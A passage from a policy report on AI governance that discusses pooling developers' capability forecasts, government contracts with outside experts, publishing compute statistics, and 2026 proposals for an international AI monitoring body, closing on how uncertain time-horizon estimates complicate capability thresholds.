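Pooling forecasts is also meaningless if the companies forecast different events. One developer's third tier might be a model that helps a novice, and another's a model that helps an expert. The AI Office would need to define a common event, much as the AI Futures Project does for its "Automated Coder", and ask every developer for the probability that it happens by each of several dates. The office would also be best placed to combine the forecasts, because they can reveal when a company plans to release its next model, which competitors shouldn't tell each other.

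Developers may have reasons to skew their forecasts, such as giving an early date to impress investors or a late one to keep regulators away. The AI Office could discourage both by keeping every forecast and later checking it against what happened. After a few years, it would have a record of how accurate the forecasts were, which nobody yet has for public forecasts of AI milestones.

### Could governments and outsiders share the work?

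The simplest arrangement is a contract, like Epoch's with the EU AI Office. Officials get expertise without hiring experts, but the advice is often confidential, so nobody else can use it or find its mistakes. A government could fix much of this by requiring contractors to publish their methods and any results that aren't sensitive.

A government could also fund an institution outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no federal body has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the Commerce Department needs. It proposes a federally funded research center that an outside organization would run for the department. Hiring would probably be easier, since such centers don't have to follow civil-service pay scales. But the center would still be exposed to political pressure, because the department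 would fund it and set its tasks. Similarly, a university hosts Singapore's institute, and the government funds it.

Collecting data by law would also help the forecasting groups if the government published some of it. The European Commission can't release individual developers' compute figures, but it could publish how many models developers have reported above 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. An official count would show how far off lists like Epoch's are.

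Even totals can reveal too much when there are few companies. If only two developers had trained models above some level and the Commission published their combined compute, each could subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Counts in broad classes reveal much less, and the Commission could leave a class blank if it contained only one or two developers. Statistics offices have long used rules like this for industries with few firms.

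Even when a law requires officials to measure something, politicians decide what they may measure. The same House committee that approved Obernolte's bill also backed a bill directing NIST to improve how people measure data centers' energy and water use. Better measurement would help energy planners, who have little data on how busy servers are. Representative Luz Rivas, a Democrat, had planned an amendment to extend the bill to data centers' effects on nearby communities. She gave up the amendment because, she said, the Republican majority threatened to drop the whole bill if she offered it.

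### An international monitoring body

On September 21, 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway proposed doing some of this work internationally. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries at its launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The supporters included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission. The leaders asked companies to give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

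The statement contains no budget, no design and no commitment to create the institution. The United States, China and the United Kingdom weren't among the original signatories, although other countries can still sign it.

Two other proposals from 2026 overlap with it.

| Proposal | Date | What it would do | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body that OpenAI supports | May | Coordinate AI safety, standards and oversight | Led by the United States, with China as a member |
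| Finland and Norway's call | September | Set standards, enable verification, convene governments | UN member states |
| António Guterres's framework | November | Manage AI risks, with independent oversight | UN member states |

OpenAI has suggested a global AI watchdog, led by the United States, that would include the two countries where most frontier AI is developed (*OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, The Express Tribune, 2026, citing a Bloomberg report). But other governments might doubt that a US-led body would be strict with American companies.

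Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries at a November 23 summit on AI safety in Barbados to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. He also called for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor would have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. Participants at the summit also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. Poorer countries could use some of that power to run tests themselves, at least on open-weight models.

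Any international body would need access to closed models, most of which belong to American companies. Unless the United States required those companies to cooperate, the body would have to ask for access, as METR and the British institute do. It could start sooner with work that needs less access, such as agreeing on common tests or collecting incident reports.

It would also have to decide when AI had crossed a threshold, which may be impossible to do precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a treaty required countries to meet when a model's time horizon passed 24 hours, they could disagree about whether this result required a meeting, because the estimate is below the threshold but the interval extends well above it. They would need to agree in advance on whose measurement would count and how likely a crossing had to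 be before they met.
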